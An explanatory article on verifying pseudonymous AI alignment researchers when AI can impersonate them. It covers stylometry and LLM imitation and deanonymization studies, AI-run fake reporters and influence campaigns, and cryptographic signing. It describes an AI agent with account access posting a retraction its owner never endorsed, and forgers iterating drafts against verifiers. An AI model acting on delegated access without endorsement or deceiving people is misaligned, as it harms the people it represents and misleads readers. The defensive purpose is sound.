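# Authenticating researchers and their claims when AI can impersonate them

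## What can be forged and what a reader needs to know

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its literature appears in forum posts, comments, preprints and social media threads and never goes through a journal, so readers decide how far to trust an argument partly by the name on it. Authenticating a researcher means checking whether the person a reader has in mind wrote the text, stands behind it, or exists at all. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes two trends that make this harder. AI systems increasingly pass for human when they write, appear on video and browse the web, and the cost of using them this way is falling. As a result, the need for human labour limits the size of a fraud less than it used to.

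The places where people discuss alignment differ widely in what they check. LessWrong is a public forum where people choose their own usernames. Moderators review a new user's first posts, but they judge the writing and don't ask for identification. The Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, shares LessWrong's database but has a much higher bar for posting. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of answers from 2021, put the number of members who could post without review at 50 to 100. People usually became members by writing good posts on LessWrong until several existing members wanted to see more. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement and carries a lot of AI safety debate. Researchers also post preprints on the server arXiv, machine-learning conferences handle submissions and reviews through the website OpenReview, people continue arguments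 on X, and open letters collect signatures.

Many of the names are pseudonyms. A pseudonym is a lasting name that is not the author's legal name but carries a record of work. Employees of an AI laboratory who criticise the company under their legal names may risk their jobs, and one of the best-known people posting from inside OpenAI uses only the name "roon". Newcomers with no degree or employer to cite have only their posts to show, and the name on those posts matters mainly because it stays the same. According to the essay *Pseudonymity and Accusations*, the EA Forum forbids revealing a user's real name, and LessWrong's moderators once banned a commenter for a week for attempting it.

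*The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, an EA Forum post, criticizes accounts that people open for a single comment and then drop. It argues that people should own the consequences of what they say, and says some burner comments show "actual cowardice". The complaint applies less to a pseudonym with years of posts, because its owner has a reputation to lose.

### Larch's retraction

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has published 40 posts on LessWrong over four years, all under the name "Larch", and nobody on the forum knows who Larch is. Larch's most cited post argues that a popular test for deceptive models doesn't work. Then a new account, "Larch_2", posts a short retraction that sounds like Larch. The poster writes that the experiments had a bug, that the conclusion is wrong, and that people should please stop citing it. The poster also apologizes for using a new account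 and claims to have lost the old password.

There are five different things a reader might want to know here, and people tend to run them together:

1. Continuity: does the retraction come from whoever wrote the 40 posts?
2. Legal identity: which legal person is it?
3. Personhood: is there a person behind the account at all, and does that person have one account in the discussion or thirty?
4. Authorship: did that person write the text?
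5. Endorsement: does that person accept the text as their own position, whoever drafted it?

For Larch, continuity matters most. Suppose the new account's owner sends a moderator a passport scan and joins a video call, and the moderator is convinced that the owner is a real person called Ana Ruiz. Nobody had ever connected Larch with that name, so the moderator still can't tell whether to believe the retraction.

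Conversely, the retraction might appear on Larch's old account because Larch gave an AI agent access to it and the agent decided on its own that the post was out of date. The agent would have the right password, so every check on the account would pass even though Larch hadn't endorsed the retraction.

### Real cases where one answer was right and another wrong

Ariel Karlinsky, a PhD student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, learned that an economics conference in Moldova had accepted his paper. He had never heard of the conference. According to The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing*, someone had submitted a real paper of his, under his name, from an email address that looked as if it could be his. Checking who wrote the paper would not have exposed the impersonation, because Karlinsky had written it. The organisers reached him only because they replied to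 the university address printed in the paper instead of the one the impersonator had used.

The journal *Results in Engineering* published a study under the name of Mohamed Shaaban, an electrical engineer in Taiwan. Shaaban is a real professor at a real university, but he wrote none of the study.

PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email the group received in February 2026 from "Michael Chen", presented as a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In April, Chen also wrote to Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concludes that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. Part of the evidence is that an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a model generated a text, classed Chen's email as fully AI-generated.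 That alone is weak evidence that Chen wasn't a person, since many human reporters let a model draft their emails. The site's public code is better evidence, because it had fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent".

A detector would have been even less useful against the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT accounts promoting the institute. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, 34 of them were copied from elsewhere on the web, some years old and some carrying the wrong author's name. A detector would correctly classify an old article by a person as human-written,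 even if the scholar named on it never wrote it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute "strongly rejects" a Le Monde article based on OpenAI's findings.

A researcher can endorse text they didn't write, for example by dictating an argument, letting a model write it up and agreeing with every sentence. But anyone can add a line at the top claiming to have done this, whether or not it is true. Moderators at the EA Forum (2026) reported low-effort AI-generated posts that opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited and endorsed them.

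### Hashes, keys and false crowds

A handful of technical terms come up whenever people try to settle these questions by something firmer than impression.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, produces 64 characters whether the file contains one word or a whole novel. Changing even one letter produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding another file with the same hash is infeasible.

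A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret and uses to sign, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy version of a method called RSA, suppose Larch's public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of Larch's text is 4. To sign the text, Larch raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.

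That 16 is the digital signature, a value computed from a text and a private key, which fails to verify if anyone alters the text. To check it, a reader raises 16 to the power of 3 to get 4,096, then divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the text so that its hash was 5, the remainder would still be 4 and the check would fail. With numbers this small, a forger could easily factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key, 7. Real RSA keys use a number of 600 digits or more, and the protection lasts as long as nobody has a practical way to factor it.

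Public keys are too long to compare by eye, so people publish a hash of the key, called a fingerprint. Larch could have put one at the foot of all 40 posts. A retraction would then arrive with a signature and a public key, and a reader would hash that key and compare the result with the fingerprint in the old posts. A match means that whoever holds Larch's usual private key signed the retraction. A mismatch wouldn't prove forgery, since the real Larch may have lost the key along with the password, but the only evidence that Larch wrote the retraction would then be its tone of voice.

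A match establishes only continuity, assuming nobody stole the key. It doesn't give a legal name, and it doesn't rule out that a committee shares the key or that an agent with access to Larch's computer signed something Larch never read.

Keys also don't show how many people are involved, because anyone can make a thousand key pairs in an afternoon. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many false identities to outvote, outnumber or mislead others. For example, one person could own twenty accounts that reply to the retraction within the hour, each with its own valid signature and each reporting that Larch had confirmed the bug in a private message. Adler and colleagues analyse a proposed remedy, personhood credentials, which would give each person at most one credential per issuer without revealing who holds it.

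### What the forger is after

Which of the five answers a forger has to falsify depends on what the forger wants.

One reason to impersonate someone is to get credit and money. In September 2026 the British science journalist Caroline Williams revealed that someone had been pitching stories to editors at *Nature* and *Science* in her name. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reports that the news section of *Science* bought one, published it and paid the impostor. The impostor had to fake a legal identity, so that the editor believed he was dealing with Williams and trusted the pitch because of her track record. The writing apparently did not have to be good, since Chernova (2026), in *Something is rotten in the state of Science Writing*, writes that the pitches were poor and that the editor did much of the article himself. The impostor had also contacted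 Williams's past sources. The scheme was exposed because one pitch happened to reach a *Nature* editor who knew her.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found that most of the six models they tested struggled to imitate an individual reviewer's writing. This is only partly reassuring, because the *Science* impostor succeeded without imitating an individual's style.

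The same theft takes a different form when the victim uses a pseudonym. Someone applying for a research job might claim, in confidence, to be the person who writes as Larch. This falsely links the applicant's legal identity to Larch's work. The real Larch may never hear of it, or may be able to object only by giving up the pseudonym.

Editors have responded to the Williams case with stricter identity checks. In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) reports hearing at a conference that *Science* now requires a video call with every journalist. Looi was also planning to check contributors through a second channel other than email. Cutts worries that AI fraud will make it harder for new voices to break in. The same worry applies to alignment research, where a video call would take away the anonymity that many pseudonymous writers want to protect.

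A forger who wants to damage a rival has to tie the fake work to the rival's legal identity. The fake study had to be linked to the real Shaaban, even though he had neither written nor endorsed it. Within days of publication, the journal's editor received an email suggesting that the article was plagiarised. Someone using the name of a co-author of the allegedly copied paper then wrote to Shaaban's colleagues, his university's president, Taiwan's ministry of higher education and two universities where he used to work. Shaaban calls it a plot to smear him. The events are consistent with that, but nobody has shown who was responsible. The journal retracted the article after his university confirmed that he had no part in it, but its publisher, Elsevier, does not remove a name from a published article merely because someone added it without consent. Shaaban now expects to have a retraction on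 his record for a paper he never wrote. Larch's false retraction would be the same attack on a pseudonym, but the forger would have to make it appear to come from the person who had been using that name.

Swaying a debate takes many apparent supporters, so the forger fakes personhood, above all the "only one" half of it. It doesn't matter who the accounts belong to as long as they look like a crowd. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds in a campaign against data centres. Domestic groups do this too. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI, an advocacy group affiliated with the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future, admitted in June 2026 that an outside vendor was behind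 several anonymous sock puppet accounts on X.

Such campaigns may achieve little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that the data-centre material had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity, and the Burke Institute's social media accounts drew little engagement. But these are only the campaigns that have been caught, and swaying a specialist forum with a few hundred active readers would take far fewer false accounts than swaying X.

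Reaching an insider is the easiest of the aims, because the forger has to fool only one person. The forger may want a quotation, an unpublished result or to start a relationship. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of another small set of users, again probably in China, who generated emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. Posing as a known colleague would mean getting past checks on continuity or legal identity, and the colleague might find out. An invented stranger has no past to contradict, so the target only has to believe that some ordinary person is writing. "Michael Chen" left a few clues: a generic reporter@ address, no trace of him online as a journalist for the site, and an offer of written questions only. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, forwarded Johnston the email he received from Chen.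 Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor whom the same site quoted in a piece on hiring, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts.

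## Judging authorship from writing style

"Michael Chen" had no earlier writing to check, but Larch has 40 posts, so a reader who doubts the retraction can at least compare it with them. Authorship verification means deciding from writing style whether two texts have the same author. Linguists did this by eye long before they had software. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that Debbie used a lot of semicolons and imitated this, but the linguists on the case could tell that she used them for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

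### How the software decides

A verification program starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for texts by the same person, even when the subjects differ. The program then measures how far apart two texts' lists are, usually by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists when each is treated as an arrow.

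Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an old Larch post is represented as (3, 4) and the retraction as (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each arrow has a length of 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96, and the distance is 0.04. A text at (5, 0) would have a cosine of 15/25, or 0.6, with the old post and a distance of 0.4.

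Those distances are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart texts by the same person and by different people usually are. Gupta and Ishihara measured this using reviews by 2,144 Amazon reviewers. They took a pair of reviews by each person, about 700 words each and on different kinds of product, and an equal number of pairs by different people. The best of the six embedding models they tried was LUAR, which had been trained on Reddit posts. With LUAR, two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.3713 apart. The threshold that best separated the groups was 0.2648, and any pair closer than that is classified as "same author". The groups overlap because some people write quite differently from one review to the next and some strangers write alike.

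### Imitations made with a prompt

Gupta and Ishihara then picked 100 reviewers whose reviews were unusually consistent and tried to forge their writing. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. One prompt contained little more than that request, while the other also described what to imitate (sentence rhythm, vocabulary, tone) and prohibited copying any sentences. With two sets of examples and two prompts per reviewer, the six models produced 2,400 fakes.

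The table gives the share of fakes that fell below the threshold and the number of sentences that matched one of the example reviews exactly.

| Model | Fakes judged "same author" | Copied sentences, short prompt | Copied sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
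| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |

Gemini's large lead comes at least partly from copying, as the last two columns show. It copied whole sentences from the reviewers' real reviews, even when the prompt forbade it, or changed only a word or two. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini's fake replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". People do repeat themselves, but the researchers found only 58 exact matches between one half of the reviewers' own reviews and the other half. Even with copying, Gemini's fakes were on average 0.3003 away from the real reviews, compared with 0.1967 between two real ones. Claude's average was 0.3770, about the same as a random stranger's.

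This kind of copying would be easy to catch in Larch's case, because the 40 posts are public and anyone can search them for sentences from the retraction. A few matches would prove nothing, since Larch may have favorite phrases, but a dozen would suggest copying.

The study also found that having a distinctive style made no reliable difference to how easily a reviewer could be imitated. For five of the six models, however, the more alike a person's reviews were, the closer the fakes came to them. Part of this may be built into the measure, because any text tends to lie farther from a scattered set of points than from a tight cluster. If the effect is real, pseudonymous writers with a consistent style are easier to impersonate, even though readers rely on that consistency to recognise them.

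Zeng and Nini had reached a similar result with an older model, GPT-4o. They had it rewrite one person's emails, text messages or tweets in another person's style, using four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence, and a more elaborate one had the model first write a checklist of the target's habits. The fakes failed to get past six authorship verification methods, some of which were better at rejecting them than at rejecting genuine texts by other people. The fakes stood out because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied and less predictable than a person's.

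Both studies tested a forger who generates one text and uses it as is. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) tested more strategic attacks with open-source models, and its best impersonation attack succeeded 78% of the time. That figure is the worst result for a verification system, not the usual one. But a forger can easily improve their chances because LUAR is free to download. They can generate a hundred retractions, measure each one against Larch's posts and publish the closest. If every Claude draft had an independent 2.5% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the hundred passed. Drafts aimed at the same author aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but a 2.5% success rate is much less reassuring when the forger can discard failed drafts.

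None of these experiments used technical prose. A moderator who wanted to run LUAR on Larch would have to reset the threshold using pairs of LessWrong posts, because the 0.2648 threshold was set on Amazon reviews. Even then, the real Larch might well fail the test, because Larch_2's retraction is much shorter than 700 words and an admission of error is a different sort of writing from an essay attacking a test.

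### Better imitations, and what people notice

The models in those two studies are also old by now. Gupta and Ishihara ran theirs in December 2025 and January 2026, and a newer model may not need any samples. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 separately and asked who wrote it. The model attributed at least one fake to the target for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had already identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify. The model was the only judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the fakes would fool a regular reader of the forum. It does suggest that writers prominent enough to be worth impersonating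 are also easier to impersonate.

Another route is fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on a chosen body of text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 authors, one at a time. Writers with master's degrees in creative writing also wrote passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. When the AI models were only prompted, readers with the same training strongly preferred the human imitations. After fine-tuning, these expert readers picked the fine-tuned model's passage as truer to the author an estimated 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. A leading AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

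Expertise may not help much against such a model. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay readers' judgments of style differed by 19.3 percentage points when models were prompted to imitate an author, but by about one point when the models were fine-tuned on the author's work. In both studies, though, readers chose between two imitations, so someone who preferred a model's imitation of Salman Rushdie to a graduate student's might still not mistake it for Rushdie's own writing.

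Experiments on whether people can tell a real person from a copy have used chat. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) recruited 114 people to have three-minute text conversations with someone they knew, or with a model posing as that person. A small open model, fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a searchable memory of them, passed as the real person in 44% of conversations. The best model working only from a prompt passed in 25%. Fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing. Participants had been warned about fakes, and they also rejected the real friend or relative in 29% of the conversations with real people.

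Friends do badly at recognizing each other in text chats, even when no AI is involved. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three acquaintances played a game in which one chatted with the other two, who both claimed to be the same person. The guesser was right in 17 of 30 rounds. In a second experiment, friends and colleagues of one of the researchers tried to tell him apart from an AI system that could search ten years of his messages, and were right 13 times out of 20. Neither score differs significantly from chance, although samples this small could easily miss a modest ability. In the rounds without AI, people who guessed wrong still reported 72% confidence on average.

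In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results among people who had known the target for at least three years. Seven of them ranked possible replies to a question, and they put his real reply first more often than any of the imitations. Five strangers who had read a short profile of him preferred one of the imitations to his real reply. The study used small models and only one target, but the difference between the two groups matters for a pseudonymous poster like Larch. Nobody on the forum has known Larch in person for years, and most readers have seen only a few of the posts, so they are closer to the strangers.

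Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was better at capturing the target's tone, while searching his old messages was better at getting his opinions right. A wrong opinion would give away most forgeries, but a retraction is supposed to contradict what the author said before. A careful reader can instead check whether Larch_2 describes the bug in the experiments precisely enough for someone to reproduce it. If so, the retraction may deserve attention whoever wrote it.

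### Most flagged posts would be genuine

If LessWrong ran a style check on every new post under an established author's name, the check's usefulness would depend on how often forgery happens as well as how good the check is.

Gupta and Ishihara report an effect size of 2.46 for LUAR, meaning that the average same-author and different-author distances are 2.46 standard deviations apart. If both sets of distances follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages is 1.23 standard deviations from each. The check would then flag about 11% of genuine posts as forged and accept about 11% of posts by other people as genuine.

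Among 10,000 posts, a forgery rate of 1 in 100 would mean 100 forgeries. If the forgers used Gemini 3 Pro and did as well as it did in the experiment, the check would miss 32.5% of the forgeries and catch the rest.

- Forged posts flagged: 67.5% of 100, or about 68.
- Genuine posts flagged: 11% of 9,900, or 1,089.
- Share of flagged posts that are forged: 68 out of 1,157, or about 6%.

The moderators would question 16 real authors for every forger they caught. Even if the check caught all 100 forgeries, only 8% of the posts it flagged would be forged, because it would still flag just as many genuine ones.

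Several of these inputs are uncertain. The real threshold of 0.2648 is below the halfway point of 0.284, so the two error rates may not be equal. The 11% comes from reviewers in general, while the 67.5% comes from the 100 most consistent ones. Results from product reviews may not hold for forum posts, and the forgery rate of 1 in 100 is invented. If forgery is rarer than that, as it probably is on a forum where most people post from their usual accounts, the share is lower still.

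Larch's case is different, because a reader has a reason to be suspicious before running any check. Say the odds are even that Larch_2 is an impostor. Out of 100 such retractions, the check would flag 34 of the 50 forgeries and about 5 or 6 of the 50 genuine ones, so a flag would raise the probability of forgery from 50% to 86%. That is worth knowing. A pass would lower it to 27%, which is not low enough for anyone to stop citing a four-year-old result. And if the forger could match the 78% success rate that Alperin and colleagues report, a pass would leave the probability at 47%. The check would have told the reader almost nothing. (This last figure borrows a success rate measured against other software, so it is only a rough guide.)

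### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Software that can link a retraction to Larch's posts can also link those posts to something Larch published under a legal name. Recent results on this second task are much stronger than those on imitation.

Desai and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. One set of texts contained 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers wrote in 2020 for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers never published the reviews or who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, and Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%. Given the conference's public list of reviewers to choose from, Fable 5.2 got 76% of a sample of 2,000 right.

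Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year and 2% for people with none. It also differed between forums, at 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Longer texts were easier to identify, at least in fiction. The model identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

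Even if a model is right only 31% of the time, someone using it to unmask anonymous writers can use its stated confidence to tell which answers to believe. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or higher. The researchers could also predict who was at risk by asking the model beforehand to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 0, and 76% of those by reviewers it rated 3.

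Much of what gives authors away is what they choose to work on and how they frame it, which "writing style" describes only loosely. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language technology and asked Opus 5.5 to name researchers who work on the topic. Given only a few keywords, it named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it was given the full text and asked instead who wrote the paper, the figure was 76%. Citing one's own work gives people away even more. In peer reviews that journals had published, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

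Human researchers are much worse than models at identifying a paper's author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), humans correctly picked the author from a few specialists in closely related areas 11% of the time, while models did so 42% of the time.

Someone trying to identify an anonymous writer can do more with web access, because an AI agent can look up details the writer has let slip. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to answer. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

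The 67% overstates the danger to someone who has tried to hide, because these people never had, as Lermen and colleagues point out. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Matching two halves of a Reddit user's activity across different film forums was harder still. A related method found only 2.8% of the matches when 99% of those it proposed had to be correct.

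Larch's risk of being identified depends on what else Larch has written. If the 40 posts are Larch's only public writing, a model that has seen them might attribute an unsigned text to "Larch", which reveals no legal name. But if Larch also publishes machine-learning papers under a legal name, Larch's position is close to that of the ICML reviewers, whom the models presumably identified from their signed work. None of these studies tested LessWrong, so the 55% doesn't carry over directly. Larch should still assume that anyone with a chatbot subscription can get a plausible guess, and that each of the 40 posts is another chance to get a confident one. Deleting the posts wouldn't help, because it wouldn't affect a model already trained on them.

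If a model were asked who wrote the retraction and answered "Larch", that would be weak evidence that Larch wrote it. For almost half of the accounts it knew best, Opus 5.5 attributed its own fakes to the people it was imitating. A forger could therefore use the same model to write a retraction and to check that it sounded like Larch.

Larch could try to write less recognisably. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how easily a text can be traced to its author and suggests safer wording. Desai and colleagues simply had a model rewrite the text to disguise its style while keeping its meaning. On a set of private peer reviews, this cut two models' success rate at identifying the author from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%, and success rates on papers hardly changed, probably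 because the content of papers is so specific.

Rewriting also creates a problem for Larch that an ordinary anonymous reviewer doesn't face. Larch needs readers to know that the posts all come from the same author, and disguising the style removes the only sign of this in the text itself. Larch could avoid the conflict by running every post through a paraphraser and digitally signing the result. Readers could then check the signature instead of relying on the style.

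## Signing a statement with a cryptographic key

A digital signature lets readers check that a new statement comes from Larch without having to judge the writing style. Bloggers had this idea long before chatbots. *PGP-Signed Comments*, a post on a physicist's blog, points out that most readers have never met the people who comment there, but would like to know that the same person wrote both a new comment and the earlier ones. The post suggests that commenters put a public key on their own websites and sign what they write.

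PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a signing and encryption program from 1991. The OpenPGP standard grew out of it, and most people use OpenPGP through a free program called GnuPG, or GPG.

### How Larch would sign

Larch starts by making a key pair and backing up the private key. Konstantin Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, for Linux kernel developers, recommends keeping a main key offline to certify other keys and using a separate signing key for daily work. If someone steals Larch's laptop, Larch can use the main key to cancel the signing key and issue a new one. The fingerprint that readers know stays the same because it belongs to the main key.

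Ryabitsev wants two backups. One is a copy on an encrypted external drive. The other is a paper printout of the private key, with the passphrase written in the margin, kept in an envelope somewhere like a bank vault. The signing key can go on a USB device that does the signing itself and never releases the key, so malware can't copy it. A PGP key normally contains a name and an email address, and neither should lead to Larch's legal name.

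Larch then has to publish the fingerprint in several places before anything goes wrong. A fingerprint that first appears next to a disputed retraction is useless, because an impostor can make a key too. The places should be independent, because if the fingerprint is only in Larch's LessWrong profile, anyone who gets into the account can replace it. Larch could put it in the profile, on a personal website, on GitHub and at the foot of each post, and have the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save copies. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer with many readers in AI alignment, does part of this on his own site, where *About Gwern* gives his public key, its fingerprint and a link to a second copy.

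Before signing a statement, Larch has to finalize the exact text and save it as a plain text file. The text should include the date, the title of the post it refers to and the address where it will appear. If Larch signed only "I was wrong, please stop citing this", anyone could paste those words and their valid signature under a different post.

Readers need the original file because websites often change text slightly. A forum might turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, which changes the hash and makes the check fail. In *Post Signing*, Cherry deals with this by publishing a short program that reproduces the exact bytes of each post. Larch could simply link to the file.

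The signature should be detached, which means it is stored in a separate small file and covers every byte of the signed file. A cleartext signature instead puts the text and the signature in one message, with marker lines around them. People can read such a message without special software, but they can't reliably tell by eye where the signed part begins and ends. GnuPG's *Cleartext Signatures Considered Harmful* (2025) advises against cleartext signatures except for legacy purposes.

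In GnuPG, Larch would run the first of these commands and a reader the second:

```
gpg --armor --detach-sign retraction.txt
gpg --verify retraction.txt.asc retraction.txt
```

SSH, which researchers mostly use to log in to remote computers, can also sign files:

```
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f larch_key -n larch-posts retraction.txt
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f allowed_signers -I larch -n larch-posts -s retraction.txt.sig < retraction.txt
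```

Here `allowed_signers` is a one-line file where the reader has put the name "larch" and Larch's public key. The label `larch-posts` prevents a signature Larch made for another purpose from passing as a signature on a post.

The reader should run the check on their own computer and take the fingerprint from an old post or an archived page, never from the message being checked. The result "Good signature from Larch" doesn't by itself prove that Larch signed the message, because the name in a PGP key is whatever its maker typed. An impostor can make a key called "Larch" in a minute, and only the fingerprint will be different.

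Larch also needs a plan for replacing the key. Ryabitsev's guide describes keys that expire after two years unless the owner extends them, which takes one command. A lost key therefore eventually expires by itself, but owners sometimes forget to extend keys they still have. The key on Gwern's page in December 2024 dated from August 2021 and was set to expire after two years. Unless he had renewed it elsewhere, it had expired more than a year earlier.

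To move to a new key, the owner signs it with the old one. John David Pressman, who writes about AI, lists the fingerprints of both his keys on his Hacker News profile and explains that he signed the new key with the old one, which has expired.

If someone steals the main key, Larch should publish a revocation certificate, a signed notice that nobody should trust the key any more. GnuPG creates one along with the key, and Larch should store a copy separately. The thief can also sign statements, including an announcement of a "new key", so readers would have to look for confirmation on Larch's other pages. They would have to do the same if Larch lost both the key and its backups, because Larch could not use the old key to sign the new one.

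### Choosing a tool

| Method | In its favour | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPGP | Has expiry dates, revocation and replaceable signing keys | Complicated, with a long history of bugs and user mistakes |
| SSH signatures | Many researchers already have the software | No standard way to announce that a key is no longer valid |
| minisign | A small program with public keys of only 56 characters | No expiry or revocation, and few readers have it |
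| Signed git commits | Cover code and data along with their history | Awkward for essays and comments |
| Sigstore | No lasting key to protect or lose | Depends on an account with a large provider, and leaves a public record |
| Own domain | Readers need no software | A hacker can alter the page, and the registration can lapse |

Larch would probably be fine with an SSH or minisign key, used only for signing statements and published on a personal domain. The key should be new, because GitHub publishes the SSH keys its users log in with. If Larch signed a statement with a key from a GitHub account under a legal name, anyone could link the statement to that name. The main reason to choose OpenPGP instead is that Larch could replace a stolen signing key without asking readers to learn a new fingerprint.

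Signed commits are useful to researchers who publish experiments. Most of them track changes to their code with Git, which lets people type any name in a commit's "Author" line. A signature makes it much harder to pass off a commit as somebody else's. Intruders gave Linux kernel developers good reason to care about this in 2011, when they compromised the main kernel.org systems. Ryabitsev writes that the site's administrators now assume an attacker could control any of their servers, so they ask users to trust the developers' signatures rather than the servers.

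With Sigstore, signers log in to an account, such as Google or GitHub, instead of keeping a long-term key. A certificate authority called Fulcio links a temporary key to that account, and the software records the signature in a public log. In an article excerpted by PyCoder's Weekly, the developer who wrote Python's plan to abandon PGP argues that this moves the work of protecting keys from volunteers to professional teams, whom developers already trust with their GitHub accounts. LWN lists the reliance on a handful of providers as a drawback. Barker (2023), a software developer who likes Sigstore overall, wants it to support a more decentralised identity model.

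The log is a bigger problem for a pseudonymous author. When someone signs in with an email account, the certificate contains the email address and stays in the log permanently. If Larch once used a personal account by mistake, anyone could find the connection, and Larch couldn't delete it. Even with a separate account, the provider might know Larch's phone number. However, Larch could also check the log for signatures that somebody else had made from the account.

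A personal domain is the least technical choice. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's website links to his accounts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, X and several other services. A reader who doubts one of those accounts can check whether the site links to it. Larch could do the same and post any retraction there, though the company that registers the domain may learn Larch's legal name.

### Craig Wright and Satoshi's keys

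The best-known case of using cryptographic keys to test a claim to a pseudonym concerns Satoshi Nakamoto, the name Bitcoin's inventor used until April 2011. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance, an industry group, sued him in London to establish that he wasn't, and won. *COPA v Wright Judgment* (Mellor, 2024) describes Wright's attempts at proof in detail.

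Wright could have proved control of a Satoshi key in minutes. The earliest bitcoins have public keys that anyone can look up, and he claimed to have the private keys for some of them. He only had to sign a new message, put the signature on a clean USB stick and let someone else check it on their own laptop. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that this test would have been reliable and would not have put the private key at risk.

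Instead, Wright gave private demonstrations in 2016. For the journalists and for Jon Matonis, a prominent figure in Bitcoin, he made and checked the signature on his own laptop. The experts agreed that this would have been easy to fake. One simple program could have printed a random string as the "signature", and another "true" as the result of the check.

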